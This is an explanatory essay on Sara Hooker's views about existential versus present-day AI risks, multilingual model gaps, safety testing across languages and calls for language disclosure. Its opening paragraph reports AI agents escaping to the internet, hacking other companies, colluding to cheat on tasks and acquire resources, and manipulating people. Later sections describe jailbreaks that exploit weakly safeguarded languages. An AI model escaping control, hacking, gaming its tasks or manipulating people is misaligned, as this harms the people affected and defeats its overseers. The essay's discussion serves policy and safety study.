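On the 2023 panel, Hooker grouped cyber threats with biological ones as "perhaps more long term", but the cyber threats came sooner than that. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes a series of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In May 2026 agents at OpenAI escaped and reached the internet, and in July they hacked other companies. Groups of them worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people.

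The article shares its title with a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so he and his co-authors have a view to defend. But the main events don't depend on their interpretation. These events supply much of what Hooker found missing at Bletchley: a specific actor, a sequence of steps and a clear account of what AI adds, since the agents chose to do these things without a human attacker. They don't show how a hacked company would lead to human extinction, which anyone who predicts that outcome still has to explain.

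Hooker spoke in Delhi three months before the first of these incidents, and the debate has since moved back towards extinction. Franzen recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These are personal judgements, and Hooker's question about where the timelines come from applies to them too.

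### Does talk of extinction crowd out other risks?

Many people share Hooker's worry that existential risk takes attention away from other harms. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another than about AI killing everyone.

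Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in style.

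People who read about existential threats became more likely to think AI could cause them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They generally stayed just as worried about bias, misinformation and job losses, which all groups considered more likely than extinction. The second experiment gave one sign of distraction. In it, these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

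This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about everything else. Hooker's version is harder to test this way because it is about which subjects summits cover and where researchers and money go. Ministers can take up fewer issues than survey respondents can worry about.

Research on political messaging gives Hooker's view some practical support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when a message stresses more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Even a campaigner who cares mainly about extinction might therefore do better to talk about these harms.

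Hooker told the Carnegie Council that existential risk takes too many resources, but she gave no figures for money or staff, and the question is still open. Counting grants and researchers would help but wouldn't settle it, because the right amount also depends on how likely and how bad the danger is. Some spending helps address both long-term and present risks. Hooker says both need the same auditing tools, and she has welcomed government safety institutes, which can bring technical experts into public service.

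### Acting on an unknown probability

Hooker's other objection is that nobody knows what probability to attach to existential risk. The usual reply is that an unknown probability isn't a probability of zero. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggests polling experts and averaging the expected harm (probability times damage) over their answers. If half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and half at zero, the average is 5%, and the expected harm is still half what it would be if they all said 10%.

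Three weeks before Hooker's interview appeared, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* cited a survey in which the median AI researcher did give extinction-level harm a 5% chance. Bengio concedes that such intuitions can't drive policy alone, but argues that governments can't wait for a firm number because laws and treaties take years. He thinks people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones should unite, since both want public oversight. He also rejects the idea that people must stop discussing one risk to protect work on another, pointing out that no one asks campaigners to stop talking about climate change for fear of hurting the fight against child labour.

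The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With 8 billion lives at stake, even that risk means 800 expected deaths.

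Price was criticising an editorial in Nature that dismissed existential risk as fearmongering. Hooker's position is milder, since she accepts that some people should work on the problem. Price's principle is a good argument for taking a risk seriously, but a government can't use it to decide how many people to assign to that risk. That depends partly on how much good the next researcher would do, and Hooker has a point when she says nobody has a measure of progress. If researchers can't tell whether they are reducing the risk, hiring more of them may not help much. But working out how to measure progress is also research that someone has to fund.

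Hooker wants governments to fund unfamiliar chips whose benefits are unknown, but she treats a similar uncertainty about existential risk as a reason for restraint. She could reply that she wants "some fraction" of resources to go to new hardware and some to every serious risk. She could also point to GPUs as proof that neglected hardware can become valuable, while work on preventing extinction has no comparable record. But if governments neglect a good chip, someone can still build it 20 years later, much as researchers eventually returned to neural networks. Nobody would be left to correct a mistake that led to extinction, so the case for spending without a firm probability is stronger for existential risk than for hardware.

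## What does Hooker ask of companies and governments on language and access?

Hooker wants people to take AI's present-day harms more seriously, including the fact that it works much better in some languages than in others. She told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that English and Chinese were "the only two languages that are served well right now by models", because developers had tuned their training methods to those two. She also said that a model trained only on American data would probably suit people in Britain, Kenya or India poorly, even if they wrote to it in English. "The language gap" is researchers' term for the difference in quality and safety between a few well-served languages and the rest.

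According to Lenovo's *Is AI on the Verge of a Meltdown?*, Hooker discussed her childhood in Mozambique and the need for multilingual AI on the podcast Life with Machines in early 2025. In the Carnegie Council interview, she gave an example of how local habits affect the use of technology from Ghana, where she had worked for Google. Uber drivers there wanted cash because they had to wait until the end of the week to collect card payments from Uber's office. Cancelling a ride would hurt their score, so they let her wait until she cancelled it herself, and it took her a month to work out why.

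### Why most languages fall behind

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and most have little text online for a model to learn from. Hooker discussed poor data quality and tokenization, among other obstacles, on the TWIML podcast in October 2023, according to Charrington's episode notes.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Developers usually build one by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while a Telugu word may stay in many small pieces. Extra tokens take longer to process, and companies usually charge by the token, so speakers of some languages wait longer and pay more for the same content. CEPA's *AI Has a Language Problem* calls this a "token tax". A question that takes 20 tokens in English and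 60 in another language costs three times as much to ask in that language, and the model can fit only a third as much of that language into its working memory.

The third cause is preference data. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on judgements about which of two answers is better, and it learns the preferences of whoever made those judgements. This is hard to avoid, even for developers who try. For a 2024 study of multilingual safety, Hooker's own team translated 10,000 examples from an English dataset and had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose the better answers.

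### Aya and the cost of breadth

Hooker mentions Cohere's Aya project more often than any other. Its first model, released in early 2024, covered 101 languages. She told the Carnegie Council that Aya was almost entirely the work of nearly 3,000 researchers around the world, and that such collaborations build expertise that outlasts any one model.

Covering so many languages had a drawback, because each added language leaves less of the model's training time and fixed number of parameters for the others. Cohere's next release, Aya 23, covered only 23 languages and outperformed the 101-language model. Aya 23 also started from a newer and stronger base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covering fewer languages. But Cohere chose to serve fewer languages better, and speakers of the other 78 or so didn't benefit from the improvement.

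### Do safeguards work in other languages?

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples, and many also run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. If the examples are mostly English, the model has to apply in Telugu what it learned in English. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes how developers in poorer countries often adopt models whose filters were designed in English, although their users may mix Hindi and English in one message. This matters to English speakers too, because an attacker can translate a request into whichever language the safeguards handle worst.

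Government AI institutes have started to measure the problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore with partners including Japan, Kenya, France and Britain, that tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, both models scored within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results.

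That gap is smaller than Hooker's remark about English and Chinese might suggest, but the average includes some bad results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. Japanese and Korean have plenty of written text, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. English wasn't always safest either, and on privacy it scored 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

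The exercise also tried an AI judge, which would be a cheap way to test many languages. Its verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often approved answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. These results come from a single run on two models that were already old by late 2026, so they are weak evidence of how the newest models behave.

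Targeted training can reduce the gap. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, which Hooker co-wrote, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts per language. The writers marked each prompt as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognise, or a local one. One local prompt, from the Filipino set, asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group long excluded from schooling, shouldn't be educated. The team then trained an early version of the smaller Aya 23 model on data in which 15% of the examples concerned safety.

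Harmful outputs fell by 54.7% across six languages, and GPT-4 chose the new model's answers to ordinary requests 71% of the time. On the prompts native speakers wrote, harm fell by 79% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, where local harms increased. Training on local examples alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, compared with 66.2% for training on global examples, which suggests that local work need not distract from general safety.

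However, GPT-4 also judged which answers were harmful, and it flagged too few. The training clearly helped, but native speakers who checked a sample still found harm in 30.5% of the retrained model's answers to these prompts, down from 56.7% for the original model. Both figures are about twice GPT-4's.

### "Just report what languages model providers cover"

Hooker made her most specific request on the Delhi panel in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's transcript, her "big ask" was to "just report what languages model providers cover". She also asked providers to report what their safety claims leave out and what they haven't tested. She accepts omissions if the company states them openly, because every system involves trade-offs.

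The trade-off in the 2024 study was in the choice of languages, so the results alone seem to contradict Hooker. The retrained models became safer in all six languages tested, and Aakanksha and colleagues concluded that one language need not lose for another to gain. But they had collected prompts in eight languages and dropped Serbian and Filipino from the experiment because Aya 23 didn't cover them. The retrained models also became slightly worse at translation.

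Hooker's argument also suits her business. She complained in Delhi that companies serve billions of people with the same "static monolithic models", and Adaption Labs is trying to sell an alternative. But the request would help her competitors' customers as much as her own, and it predates the company. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), which she co-wrote while at Cohere, had already called for more transparency about languages and pointed out that developers didn't routinely list the ones they supported. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that academic researchers also often failed to document which languages they had studied.

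A disclosure of the kind Hooker wants could be very short. This one is for an invented model, and all the figures are made up:

| Language | General ability | Safety test | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Tested | 1,000 prompts, human reviewers | 4% |
| Hindi | Tested | 1,000 prompts by native speakers, human reviewers | 7% |
| Kiswahili | Tested | 300 machine-translated prompts, AI judge | 5% |
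| Telugu | Tested | None | Unknown |
| All others | Not tested | None | Unknown, though the model may reply |

A hospital in Hyderabad considering this model for Telugu-speaking patients would know to run its own safety tests first. A buyer in Nairobi could see that the 5% for Kiswahili is less reliable than the 7% for Hindi. A single overall score would hide these differences. If 90% of test prompts are in English and a model handles 95% of those safely, it can fail on 45% of the prompts in other languages and still score 91% overall.

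The last row matters because models answer in languages their makers don't claim to support. One of the two models in the joint exercise officially supported only English, and neither officially supported Cantonese, yet reviewers found their Cantonese answers reasonably safe in the areas they tested. Users therefore can't tell from a list of supported languages where a model will work or where anyone has checked its safeguards.

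### What companies have agreed to

The day before Hooker spoke, India's IT minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Under the commitment on multilingual evaluation, companies and governments will develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing models in under-represented languages, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The commitments are voluntary, and this wording is about building tests. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment but want companies to publish their results regularly and let independent researchers test the models too.

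The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's template for the summary covers the languages in the data. A Telugu speaker could learn from the summary that a model was trained on some Telugu, but not whether anyone tested its refusals in Telugu.

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, came close to endorsing Hooker's request. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, recommends reporting results for each language and lists a standard disclosure format as work still to be done.

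### Would disclosure change anything?

Jibu Elias, a researcher and activist who spoke after Hooker in Delhi, described tribal communities in Telangana, Chhattisgarh and Jharkhand whose languages are missing from Google's Gemini and other models. A published list of supported languages would only tell these communities what they already know, but it would help people who choose a model for others, such as hospitals and ministries, and regulators who want to compare companies. Hooker's request might even backfire, because the easiest way for a company to comply honestly is to claim support for English alone and let everyone else use the model at their own risk. A rule would therefore need to cover the languages people use.

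Testing is also expensive. The joint exercise had 699 prompts in its full set, so 100 languages would need about 70,000, preferably rewritten for each culture. Even a well-translated prompt may not test what it was meant to. One prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese reviewers were applying Canadian law, under which the poem was already out of copyright. The Frontier Model Forum says most safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. It proposes full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum safety standard for the rest. The expense and difficulty of testing are a good objection to testing everything, but not to Hooker's request, because writing "not tested" costs nothing.

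Companies might narrow the gap in quality between languages just by building larger models, but that wouldn't necessarily make the models safe in every language. Hooker told the Carnegie Council that larger models usually do better across languages because they can learn rarer patterns. A model that is weak in Telugu may answer a harmful request with gibberish, as one did in the joint exercise, while a more fluent model could give real help. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* argues that even when companies invest in other languages, the safety work tends to come later and be less thorough.

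Investment isn't spreading evenly either. In February, CHIA (2026), a Cambridge University research centre, summarised a study of language AI which found that resources are clustering around a few "winner" languages and that the gap is widening. Because this finding is about resources, a large model could still be improving in a neglected language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that better benchmark scores don't show whether a system meets its speakers' needs. Another reason to publish results by language for the newest models is that they would help settle how much scale achieves.

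### Energy, consent and public expertise

In the Carnegie Council interview, Hooker asked for energy labels that let people compare a model's performance with the energy it uses, much as travellers can compare emissions when booking flights. She said most of the energy goes into running popular models, so a label that counted only training would miss most of it. The EU AI Act requires developers to document a general-purpose model's known or estimated energy use for regulators, but Hooker wants ordinary users to see it too.

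She also wants better ways for people to opt out of AI companies training on their writing. A website owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to copy the site's pages. But the owner has to know about the file and, to keep out AI companies in particular, name each company's program, and compliance is voluntary. Hooker said Cohere respected such requests, but that the system puts too much of the burden on individuals.

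Hooker wants governments to provide technical staff and money. She said officials need enough expertise to ask whether a model should be better, and she welcomed the safety institutes for that reason. She praised AI Singapore, a national programme that builds a regional model with neighbouring countries and trains local experts as it does so, and suggested that governments subsidise companies doing similar work. Cohere was one of those companies, so it stood to gain from such subsidies. Singapore later led the joint safety tests, which suggests that this kind of expertise is useful beyond a single model. But Southeast Asia alone has more than a thousand languages, and even a regional model will leave out most of them.
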